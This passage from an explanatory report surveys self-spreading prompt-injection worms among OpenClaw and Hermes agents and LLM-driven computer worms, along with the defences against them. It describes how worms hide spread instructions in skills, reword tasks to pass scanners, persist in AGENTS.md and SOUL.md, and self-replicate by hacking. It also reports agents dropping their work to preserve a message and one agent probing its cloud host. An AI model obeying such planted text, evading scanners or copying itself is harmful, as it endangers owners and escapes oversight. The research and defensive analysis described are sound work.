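| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The skill route worked best overall. GLM-5 resisted most web pages and direct messages but accepted 90% of the infected skills. Skills normally come with set-up instructions, so a request to change AGENTS.md looks less suspicious in a skill than in a message from another agent.

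The worm also succeeded more often when it could retry within a conversation. It succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2 on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%, while its success rate against Kimi-K2.5 rose from 22% to 40%. Testing an attack only once can therefore greatly understate the risk in a chat where the attacker can retry.

The researchers restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 further trials, and the worm's text stayed in AGENTS.md in all 90. The harmful task ran at 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

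The researchers also let 90 chains of infection run for up to five hops from agent to agent. The average chain reached 4.8 hops through skills and 4.1 through web pages, both of which stayed the same between hops. Chains through direct messages averaged only 3.0 hops, because each model had to write the worm out again and the wording weakened along the way. For instance, an order from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a colleague.

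The worm needed rewriting for Hermes Agent, a separate program with a similar design. Hermes scans skills with more than 65 rules when the owner installs them. The scanner blocked the original harmful tasks every time but never flagged the instruction to spread, which was written in ordinary language. Versions with reworded tasks passed the scan and infected the agent in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for infection through skills on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes also loads a skill's full text only when it needs it, which gave the worm fewer chances to run.

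### Which defences stopped it

The simplest defence is to add rules to the agent's instruction files. The researchers copied three sets of rules from advice that OpenClaw users had published, and tested them on four of the models. Without rules, 65% of attacks succeeded. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, a rule to treat outside text as data reduced it to 53%, and a rule never to change the agent's files at an outsider's request reduced it to 37%. The models often read the protective rule and the worm in the same file, gave them equal weight, and followed the one with the more concrete steps.

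OpenClaw also has two kinds of control that work outside the model. An owner can limit which shell commands the agent may run, or turn on a sandbox that runs its tools in a temporary container. The table shows how often each stage of the attack succeeded:

| Control | Worm wrote itself into AGENTS.md | Harmful task ran | Worm passed itself on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
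| Limits on shell commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 0% overall for command limits is misleading because the limits stopped the harmful task but not the infection, since OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool. Infected agents still spread the worm without carrying out the harmful task, and an attacker could still harm the agents' owners by finding a task that needed no shell commands.

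The sandbox stopped the worm because the worm's changes never reached the real AGENTS.md, and the container was deleted at the end of the session. This protection works regardless of the model's judgement or the worm's wording, as long as the container holds and the real AGENTS.md is outside it. Running all of OpenClaw in a virtual machine, including its instruction files, does not stop the worm, because the worm can still write to AGENTS.md there.

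Few owners seem to use this sandbox. In April 2026 the researchers searched GitHub for OpenClaw settings files and could read 82 of those they found. None turned on the sandbox, and only three limited shell commands. Many owners had thought about security, since 51 of the files required a login to contact the agent, but a login doesn't stop the worm, which arrives through chats the agent has already joined. The sample is small compared with 40,000 installations, and people who publish their settings may differ from other owners. Still, the sandbox was off by default, and most people keep default settings.

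Owners also have practical reasons to leave controls off. One GitHub user reported that the system for approving commands took up 20 to 30 minutes a day. A sandbox that discards changes to AGENTS.md would also discard changes the owner wanted to keep. *AgentWorm* recommends shipping OpenClaw with the sandbox on by default.

### Projecting an outbreak

The researchers used their success rates to project how the worm might spread among 40,000 agents. In their model, each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, and owners clean up a fixed share of infections in each cycle. A cleaned agent can catch the worm again, so the outbreak tends towards a steady level instead of burning out. If s is the worm's success rate per contact and c is the share cleaned per cycle, the two competing rates are

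b = ln(1 + 5s) for infection and g = −ln(1 − c) for cleaning,

and the share of agents infected at the steady level is 1 − g/b. The logarithms convert growth per cycle into continuous rates. The ratio b/g is the reproduction number of 21 to 32 given in the first section.

Take Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, with s = 0.40. Then b = ln 3, or about 1.10. If owners clean up 5% of infections per cycle, g is about 0.051, and the infected share settles at 1 − 0.051/1.10, or about 95%. If they clean up 50% per cycle, g is about 0.69 and the share settles at about 37%. The same formula gives the other rows:

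| Success rate per contact | Infected with 5% cleaned per cycle | Infected with 50% cleaned per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 84% (Minimax-M2.5) | 97% | 58% |
| 63% (average of five models) | 96% | 51% |
| 40% (Kimi-K2.5) | 95% | 37% |
| 37% (strictest written rules) | 95% | 34% |
| 4.2% | 73% | 0% |

The 4.2% in the last row is the success rate that *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports for injections against four combined defences. Those were different attacks on different systems, but the row shows how little a low success rate helps when clean-up is slow. The outbreak dies out only if b is smaller than g, which means

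s < c / (5 × (1 − c)).

With 5% cleaned per cycle, the success rate has to fall below about 1%, and with 50% cleaned, below 20%. The formula lets owners clean up new infections in the cycle in which they occur. If they can only start in the next cycle, the second threshold drops to 10%.

The model also does not fix the length of a cycle. If agents contact five others every hour, cleaning up 50% per cycle means finding half of all infections within an hour. If they do so once a week, it means finding half within a week, which is an ordinary response time. The steady level therefore shows how contact and clean-up trade off, but it does not forecast infections among OpenClaw agents.

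### Whether agents mix evenly

The projection assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. The researchers did not measure how often real OpenClaw agents meet, and many agents probably talk mainly to their owners. Zha and Wang (2026) write in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* that the agents are usually designed as personal assistants for one trusted operator, but that people sometimes place them in group channels.

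The result changes if agents meet only in fixed groups. Suppose each chat has six members and the worm infects every member of a chat it enters. After infecting the other five, it can spread only through members who belong to a second chat. If 10% of agents do, the five victims carry it into an average of 0.5 new chats, and the outbreak ends after about two chats, however persuasive the worm is. It keeps growing only if more than 20% of agents belong to a second chat.

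Experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues support the same conclusion. They placed one infected agent in a team of six. Its ideas often spread when it could message the whole team, but when it could reach only one teammate, who could reach the others, they usually stopped with that teammate.

Uneven contact can also favour a worm. One popular skill can reach thousands of agents at once, and a Moltbook post can reach any agent that reads the site. But hubs like these also give defenders one place to act. ClawHub can delete a skill and a hosting company can take down a web page, which cuts off the two routes with the longest chains. Nobody can delete a worm that travels only in direct messages, but its wording weakens as it spreads. The projection leaves out both effects.

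The researchers expect the worm to spread more slowly in real use than in their tests. Busy chats would bury it among other messages, people might notice an odd request to change settings, and some platforms would shorten or filter the text.

### A worm that crosses from one program to another

In May 2026, Zha and Wang challenged the idea that a mix of agent programs might slow an outbreak, an idea supported by the need to rewrite a worm for Hermes. They tested three open-source agent programs, withholding their names while the developers worked on fixes. In each, one message led to a chain of three infections with no further human action. A fourth chain crossed between programs through a shared messaging channel, without any changes to suit the new program.

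Their worm relied on scheduled turns, in which an agent periodically wakes up and reads a file of pending tasks. If the worm is in that file, the model reads it on the next turn and may send it to a shared channel. A tool they wrote found 31 files across the three programs that could carry a worm this way. Models obeyed text more often when the program inserted it like a user's request, as it does with pending tasks, than when it was inserted as background instructions.

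Zha and Wang also used one language model to generate versions of the worm, a second to summarise and reword them as real agents would, and a third to judge what survived. The optimised versions kept their purpose better than ordinary ones. Such optimisation could weaken the natural limit that shortened direct-message chains in the OpenClaw tests, although Zha and Wang published only the general trend.

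They also got a low-privilege agent to pass instructions to one that could run any code, and the second agent carried them out. Restricting the first agent's own tools would not have prevented the harm.

The evidence is thinner than for OpenClaw. The study reports 100% success on the two models it compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the number of trials, and both models were old by 2026. The chain was also short, at three hops. The study shows that a worm can cross between programs but doesn't measure how often this would happen.

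Their defence, RTW-A, aims at the sequence that such a worm needs. Untrusted text enters a file, the model later reads the file, and the agent then does something risky, such as sending a message or changing its settings. RTW-A breaks the sequence in four places:

- If a file contains untrusted text, the program does not show it to a model that can still take risky actions. Simple tools may still process the file if they report only limited results, such as an error code.
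- Files that define the agent's identity and rules are sealed while it runs. Only an administrator can change them, for example with a signed update.
- New memories wait in a separate store. The program loads them at start-up only if they fit a fixed format that has no room for commands or standing instructions.
- After the model reads anything from an outsider, it loses the ability to take risky actions until the program resets its context or an outside check clears the text. A person can also approve a particular action.

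The last rule enforces the principle from the first section that a model's privileges should fall to the level of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence under these rules. The first rule stops a worm that comes back through a file, and the last stops one that arrives directly in a message.

The proof holds only if the surrounding program detects every read and every risky action, and keeps its labels on files accurate between sessions. A shell command that copies a file without the program detecting it would break these assumptions. The rules are also inconvenient, because an agent that has read a stranger's email cannot answer it without approval. Zha and Wang tried the defence on one of the three programs, where it blocked all their attacks without disrupting normal work. They did not publish how often it stopped legitimate actions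 or how much it slowed the agent.

### "Mind viruses"

In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, published experiments on "mind viruses", ideas or goals that make an agent pass them on to other agents in ordinary conversation. Some were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate people. The researchers had a language model write candidate texts, kept those that spread best, and asked for variations on those over several rounds.

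In the team of six coding agents, an agent counted as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas spread more widely. Some teams that adopted the harmful belief dropped their work and wrote scripts to preserve the message. In 1 trial of 20, an agent also used a command that probed the cloud service it was running on.

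A second set of experiments imitated a large, loosely connected network. Two agents with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md met briefly and exchanged messages. The researchers then erased both agents' conversations, leaving only their files, and paired the infected agents with new partners. They used this set-up to test four actions that a text could carry, including saving a cryptocurrency advertisement in a text file, deleting the owner's files and running an unknown installer. All four spread on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

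Agents with the text in SOUL.md infected 55% of their partners, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in another file. When the latter failed to infect a partner, it was usually because they never brought the subject up. At these rates, an agent would have to meet about two partners to infect one on average if the text was in SOUL.md, and about six if it was in another file. Stopping agents from editing SOUL.md would therefore slow a worm considerably, even if they could still save the text elsewhere.

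The researchers found no text that spread on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action texts as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Agents with work to do spread the texts less, mainly because they got distracted. Agents whose instructions described the meeting as a social network trusted their partners less.

A one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas, added to SOUL.md, stopped the action texts completely. The researchers then tried more than 150 new texts over 15 rounds to get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, but none spread further than one agent. Some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to remove the text.

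This result does not necessarily contradict the OpenClaw tests, in which the strictest written rules still let 37% of attacks through, because the attacks differed. The texts that spread in the August experiments had to tell the agent openly to pass them on, and the warning described exactly that. The earlier worm disguised the same request as routine set-up, often inside a skill, and its victims ran other models. No one has tested the August warning against that worm. For now, the warning is an extra measure that is easy to add, but the evidence for the sandbox is stronger.

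Ideas also changed as agents retold them. One began as praise for American technology and ended as a remark about the kind of computer the agents ran on. The versions that lasted contained instructions for each agent to copy the text exactly, which also makes them easier for a filter to find.

### Attempts on Moltbook and other real cases

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook and tried to spread their texts through posts, but the method that had worked in conversation failed. Agents were more suspicious of posts, and other posts diluted the message. They had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash only after combining the text with ordinary malware, an installer that overwrote the agent's SOUL.md.

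They then searched 1.4 million posts from the real Moltbook, dated up to 18 March 2026. After removing one large spam campaign, they filtered the rest by keyword and had a language model judge the results. About 2,000 posts from about 400 accounts were attempts to spread something like a mind virus. Some groups of these posts looked at first like successful outbreaks, but a few accounts had written most of each group.

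In the clearest case, posts contained a request for agents to write in a particular forum, repeat the request in all their future posts and save it in memory. Seven accounts that posted at the same regular rate produced most of the activity. A few other agents complied, but they stopped soon after the seven did, and the request spread one hop at most.

A mock religion called Crustafarianism came closest to spreading. Its installer, like the researchers' own, replaced the agent's SOUL.md, and the new version contained the religion's teachings. One account wrote most of the posts, but other agents stayed active for a while after that account slowed down. Fewer than ten posts from other agents passed on the installation instructions. People had also heard of the religion online, so some owners may have installed it themselves.

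The search could have missed worms that avoided the chosen keywords or spread only in private chats, and it ends in March. Within those limits, it is good evidence against a large outbreak on Moltbook. The result may also mean that attackers had little reason to build a worm there. A spammer can reach every agent on the site by posting repeatedly, so a message that gets agents to copy it is worth the effort only when some agents are out of direct reach.

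The closest report since then, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026), described on 26 October 2026 a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. The agent has no known link to OpenClaw or Moltbook, and recruiting agents for a central operation does not by itself make it a worm.

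## Worms that use a language model to plan their attacks, from May 2026

The worms that researchers spread among OpenClaw agents could infect only programs that read text and act on it. A worm can also use a language model to examine each computer it reaches and work out how to break in, so the victim does not need to run an AI agent. Three research groups published tests of this idea between May and October 2026, all in laboratories and against targets they had deliberately made vulnerable.

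### Why one patch stopped WannaCry

In 2017 WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted the UK's National Health Service. It relied on one exploit, EternalBlue, so a computer with Microsoft's March patch was safe from it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that some worms carry several exploits, but their makers still choose them in advance. Until now, patching against all of a worm's exploits has been enough to stop it.

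A worm with a language model has no fixed list. It can look at what a machine runs, choose an attack that fits, and try another if the first one fails. This makes patching less effective. Suppose that owners have patched any given flaw on 90% of machines, and that without patches each infected machine would infect five others. A worm with one exploit can infect the remaining 10%, so its reproduction number falls to 0.5 and the outbreak ends. A worm that can use any of five flaws finds at least one of them open on

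1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

of machines, so its reproduction number is still about 2. Owners would have to patch each flaw on about 96% of machines to bring it below one. The calculation assumes that patches are independent. In practice a neglected machine tends to lack many patches at once, so the true share would lie somewhere between 10% and 41%.

The worm also needs somewhere to run its model. If it uses a commercial provider's model, the provider can close the account. If it copies an open-weight model onto the computers it has taken over, no provider is involved, and the victims pay for the electricity and hardware. But the model's weights take up gigabytes, and running them at a useful speed usually requires a GPU.

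### Early tests, and Palisade's in May 2026

In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had already published RepliBench, which tests parts of this process. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining resources, stealing model weights, copying them to new computers and staying there for long periods. The five leading models the researchers tested succeeded on many tasks, but they concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication.

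Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a more alarming conclusion from a simpler test. They connected models to tools for operating a computer, told them to copy themselves, and counted a trial as successful only if a separate working copy was running at the end. In December 2024 they reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. In March 2025 they reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, including one whose model had only 14 billion parameters. However, the models did not have to break into anything. They only had to install software and start the copy, which is ordinary system administration.

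In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a security research lab, tested an agent that also had to break into the computer it copied itself to. It had to find a flaw in a website running on that computer, use it to obtain login credentials, and then set up a working model there with a copy of its own program and instructions. The researchers used four common types of website flaw. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, they believe this was the first documented case of AI replicating itself by hacking.

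Open-weight models could copy their own weights, but the commercial models installed a Qwen model instead because their weights stay on the provider's servers.

| Model carrying out the attack | Weights it copied | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
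| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |

The 33% success rate for Qwen3.6-27B matters more for a worm than the 81% for Opus 4.6, which applies only to the first step. The copy that Opus 4.6 leaves behind is a Qwen model, so the next attack succeeds at Qwen's rate. If the copies run Qwen3.6-27B and each gets one attempt, the chance of infecting three machines in a row is 0.81 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 9%. At a 33% success rate, a copy has to attack three such machines on average to produce one more copy. Qwen3.6-27B also ran on a single A100, a data-centre GPU that an attacker could find in many company networks but not in most homes.

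Air and colleagues showed that a successful copy could attack a new target and produce further copies. They tested whether models could do this when told to, so the result is little evidence of whether a model would do so unprompted. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the result mainly as a sign of where AI hacking tools are heading, and less as evidence that AI is escaping human control.

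### The Toronto worm, June 2026

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, built a worm that had to deal with a network of unfamiliar machines. It used one open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. In earlier evaluations, researchers had dismissed models of this size as too weak to pose a serious hacking threat.

The test network had 33 hosts, a mix of Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices such as printers. When the worm took over a host with a GPU, it installed a copy of the model there. Infected devices too weak to run a model sent their queries to one of these hosts. Removing the attacker's original machine would not have stopped the worm, because each infected GPU host could run the model for the others.

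The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated virtual network of 33 hosts and without intervening. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of infections in each run averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven. The preprint gives the 23.1 hosts as 73.8% of the network, but the correct figure is 70%. The 73.8% matches 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 identified flaws. The preprint's 61.8% figure for replication is correct.

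Individual attacks failed more often than these totals suggest. In his newsletter, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives the success rates as about 80% for detecting a flaw, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying the worm to the new machine, or about 37% for all three steps. The worm probably reached a larger share of the network over a whole run because it could return to a machine after failing. Two independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, would have a 60% chance of at least one success, which is close to the share of the network the worm reached.

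In three cases the worm exploited flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. It read the security advisories during the attack and worked out how to exploit the flaws. GAO's auditors worried in their 1989 report that publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw is. At that time, people needed time to turn that information into an attack, but the Toronto result suggests that a worm could do it without them. Guan and colleagues note that the patch for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited came out months before either worm struck, but many organisations still had not installed it.

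The test favoured the worm. The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* reports that the researchers had planted at least one real-world flaw on every machine, and that the network had no antivirus, firewall or endpoint detection (software that watches each computer for suspicious activity). The results therefore show how well the worm can use existing flaws, but not how many it would find on a typical company network or how long it would go unnoticed there.

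The worm also spread slowly. Its longest chain reached 5.1 generations in 168 hours, or about 33 hours per generation, which would give a security team that noticed the first infection time to respond. According to Gizmodo, the researchers expect spread to get faster as devices run models more efficiently and models get better at finding flaws.

Guan and colleagues answer part of this criticism by pointing out that they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding its activity, because that would have helped criminals and was not needed to prove the point. They also withheld details of how the worm works and, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, did not disclose which model they used. These precautions are sensible, but they make the results hard for others to check. The preprint was still under peer review, and the team plans to release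 the test network publicly and share the worm only with vetted researchers.

### Small models on TV boxes, October 2026

The Toronto worm needed GPUs, which most household devices lack. On 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether a worm could run on cheap electronics. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They call the threat a weight-based replicator, a program that carries its model's weights from device to device or downloads them again from a public site. They ran three separate experiments.

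The first tested whether cheap devices have enough computing power. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech article, says each had 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B model. They connected the boxes and split the model across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed a 500-token answer, about a page of text, takes 21 minutes.

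The second experiment tested whether a small model could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware without help. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. The types included Apple computers, servers, a gaming PC and the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA board that robot builders often use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A person has to prepare a version of ordinary malware for each type of processor, so a model that can do this itself removes some of that work.

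The researchers also let each copy leave notes for the next. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. The model's weights didn't change, so the improvement came only from the notes.

The third experiment tested a full cycle of replication, from finding a new device to spreading onward from it. It used eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, isolated from the Internet. Each had an open debugging port, meant for developers, that required no login. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

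GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up over a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but did not use this option well. Switching off the one server that ran GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread, whereas a real replicator would not depend on a single server.

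Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026). They also describe the third experiment's results as an upper bound because of the open port, according to Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026).

No one has publicly shown a single model that can break into computers, copy itself and run on cheap hardware. The three studies have each shown part of this. In Palisade's study, Qwen3.6-27B broke into computers and copied itself, but it needed a data-centre GPU. In Anthropic's study, Gemma ran on TV boxes, but it did not break into them or copy itself.

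### What a botnet like Kimwolf could run

To estimate how large an AI worm might become, Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices that criminals control). At its peak, Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Criminals secretly routed other people's Internet traffic through the box owners' connections. The security company Synthient documented Kimwolf at the start of 2026.

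According to Centrum.cz, a worm that took over a similar number of boxes could run about 133,000 copies of the model. That is 15 boxes per copy, as in the experiment. Together, the copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 H100s, a type of NVIDIA data-centre GPU. At 0.39 tokens per second each, they would produce about 52,000 tokens per second in total, but each copy would need 21 minutes to write a page of text.

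Even this estimate may be generous. The boxes in the experiment were connected directly, but Kimwolf's were in different homes. The pieces of a split model have to exchange data for every token, and home Internet connections would probably slow them further. A split model also stops working if it loses a box. If each of the 15 boxes has a 95% chance of staying online until the copy has finished its work, the chance that all of them do is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. The worm would need spare boxes or a way to replace lost pieces.

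Growth would also be slow. Centrum.cz reports that setting up a model would take 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger. If the number of copies doubled every four days, one copy would become 133,000 after about 17 doublings, or ten weeks. NotPetya reached thousands of companies far more quickly. But owners rarely check a TV box for malware, so a worm there might go unnoticed for ten weeks. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), the researchers told AFP that the estimate was rough because it rests on one type of device and one past botnet.

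### How near the threat is

Zhou and Freeman expect models of up to 30 billion parameters to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and small replicators to become possible soon after. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said in September that within a year or less AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a claim that surprised many security specialists.

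The end-of-year projection covers only performance in a test where the devices needed no password, so a model that passes may still fail against a device that has one. The model would also have to run on the infected devices, and a 26-billion-parameter model did so only when split between 15 boxes.

Much smaller models fit on cheap hardware but make elementary mistakes. Saxton ran a model with one billion parameters on the single-board computer that controls some of the lights in his house, and gave it a list of three devices to operate. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was a one-evening test of an older model, but a worm has to get dozens of steps right in a row.

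Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, thinks self-replicating models will arrive, but doubts that Anthropic's tests show what they will look like. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, published on 31 October, he called the break-in trivial. He also called the term "self-replicating" somewhat misleading, because the model was spread in pieces and no device received a full working copy of the attacker. He expects a real AI botnet to leave a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Such a botnet would be easier to build than a self-replicating model and would need much less of each device, but it might also give defenders something to shut down.

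Bailey co-wrote a study of Mirai, a 2016 botnet that spread to routers and cameras by trying default passwords. One Mirai attack took Amazon, Twitter and other large sites offline for many users. Mirai ran on several types of processor, but people had to prepare a version for each. Bailey said AI will change the economics of such attacks by automating this work, and that it is "not going to do new stuff".

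Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that the findings fit related research but that nobody had independently verified them. He thinks people who use AI to improve their attacks are currently a bigger threat than AI acting on its own. The attacks in earlier sections support his view, since people chose the targets in the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, and the Nx malware used AI agents only to search for files. No criminal is publicly known to have released a worm that plans its own attacks.

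Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, told Engadget that he would have started to worry about such worms in the summer of 2027. He added that Anthropic probably knows more than he does about where research is heading. Engadget also asked whether the warning was marketing, since Anthropic filed to go public soon afterwards. Canal thought it more likely that AI companies fear each other's recklessness. Anthropic also published the results that weaken its case, including the failures of the smaller models.

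The researchers can reasonably defend leaving the debugging port open in their tests, because some of the boxes in the Kimwolf botnet came from the factory with the same port open. Standard Android keeps the port closed until the owner enables it and asks for confirmation before a new computer can connect, but makers of cheap boxes often use altered versions. The open port is therefore more realistic for those boxes than it would be for a phone. Zhou and Freeman also argue that AI agents may work through many obscure devices that human attackers would consider not worth the effort. This is plausible, but their tests did not measure it.

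For *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed experts on what would happen if the ability to build such worms became widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small and the estimates very uncertain. An earlier worm, NotPetya, caused over $10 billion of damage.

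### Patching and segmentation

Patching still works against a worm that can choose its attack, since the model needs some flaw or weak password to use, but patches have to cover more flaws, and sooner. The Toronto worm used flaws from published advisories, so a company that takes a month to install a patch would be exposed for most of that month. Guan and colleagues suggest using their method for defence, with an agent that finds and fixes flaws in a network before a worm arrives. Such an agent needs wide access to the network, which would make it a valuable target.

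Segmentation does not depend on knowing which flaw the worm will use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that segmentation, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected hosts and patching would still block the Toronto worm's paths. It considers the experiment stronger evidence of a worm's ability to adapt than of its ability to stay hidden.

A worm of this design also depends on a few machines. An infected printer has to send its queries to a host with a GPU, so a network that blocks printers and cameras from contacting those hosts would leave the infected device without a model. Companies usually have far fewer GPU machines than other computers, so they could guard those few more closely. This protection would weaken if small devices could run a capable model themselves, and TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic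 says* notes that some new security cameras and video-conferencing equipment contain chips for running small models.

At home, the nearest equivalent is to put a TV box on the router's guest network, away from computers and phones. This protects the other devices, but a worm on the box could still attack boxes elsewhere over the Internet.

### Looking for a model in the traffic

A worm that carries a model has to move far more data than an ordinary worm. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's researchers expect defenders to notice these downloads and the unusual traffic between infected machines. A worm could copy itself more slowly to avoid attention, but that would slow its spread.

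Watching for large downloads would work better on some networks than on others. A security team could set an alarm for a printer that downloads 4.5 gigabytes, which is unusual, but a streaming box may download that much in under two hours of high-definition video. Splitting a model across devices also reduces the amount each one downloads. At four bits per parameter, Gemma's 26 billion parameters take up about 13 gigabytes, or less than one gigabyte for each of 15 boxes. A provider would therefore learn more from the source of the data than from its size. Large uploads from a TV box, or constant traffic between boxes in different homes, would be harder to explain than a large download.

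Egress control could block the public sites that host model weights, which few printers or cameras have any reason to contact. The worm could still copy the weights from another infected machine, so defenders would also have to limit traffic within the network.

TechRadar also describes a variant that avoids large transfers by stealing passwords or keys for a commercial AI service and running on that service's models. It would be much harder to spot in network traffic, but the provider could cancel the stolen keys, refuse the requests or alert the owner. Attackers have already used the first step of this method, testing cloud keys stolen through a malicious LiteLLM release to see which models they could reach.

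### Device makers and Internet providers

Many household devices cannot be patched. In *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that phones and computers are fairly secure because large companies employ engineers to fix them, while cheap connected devices have no such engineers. Owners often have to replace the device.

Zhou and Freeman therefore look to manufacturers to ship devices with secure settings. The UK already bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices, which closes the route that Mirai used. The ban doesn't cover open debugging ports, so it would not by itself have stopped Kimwolf. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act would come closer because it requires secure default settings, but its main duties don't start until December 2027.

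Makers could also design a device to run only software they have signed, so a worm would have trouble starting the program that runs its model. The model's weights are data, though, and a signature check on programs would not examine them. A device that comes with signed software for running AI models might therefore load the worm's weights, unless it also checks signatures on models.

Internet providers can act on devices that nobody will patch. Anthropic suggests that providers notify customers who have an infected device at home, then restrict their connection to a short list of safe websites until they have dealt with it. Engadget reports that this worked very well when providers did it during the Mirai outbreak.

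The measure works particularly well against a slow worm. If a copy takes five days to produce another, and providers cut off infected homes after four days on average, each copy makes 0.8 new ones and the outbreak shrinks. A worm that copied itself in minutes would finish spreading long before the notice arrived. Detecting infections is the difficulty, since a provider can only notify customers whose infected devices it has identified.

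Device owners can do a little to protect themselves. In *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, a post for the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) recommends installing updates, buying from makers that provide them, and avoiding unofficial app stores that promise free streaming. Schneier was more pessimistic, because buyers cannot tell which devices are safe.

He also objected that these proposals leave the work to device makers and Internet providers while AI companies take no responsibility. He argued that people can always stop a runaway AI by switching computers off. That is true of one computer, but the owners of two million boxes in private homes would have to know that something was wrong before they switched them off, and Kimwolf's victims didn't know. His stronger point is that AI companies should be liable for damage, as makers of other products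 are.

Applying a liability rule to open-weight models would be difficult. Canal told Engadget that nobody has found a robust safeguard to stop such a model from acting as a worm, and that in his company's tests almost any published method of removing safeguards worked. A company can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the rule would have to influence the decision to release it. The experts in GovAI's survey disagreed about which release policies would reduce the risk most.

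## AI agents that left their test environments, and how isolation is built, from July 2026

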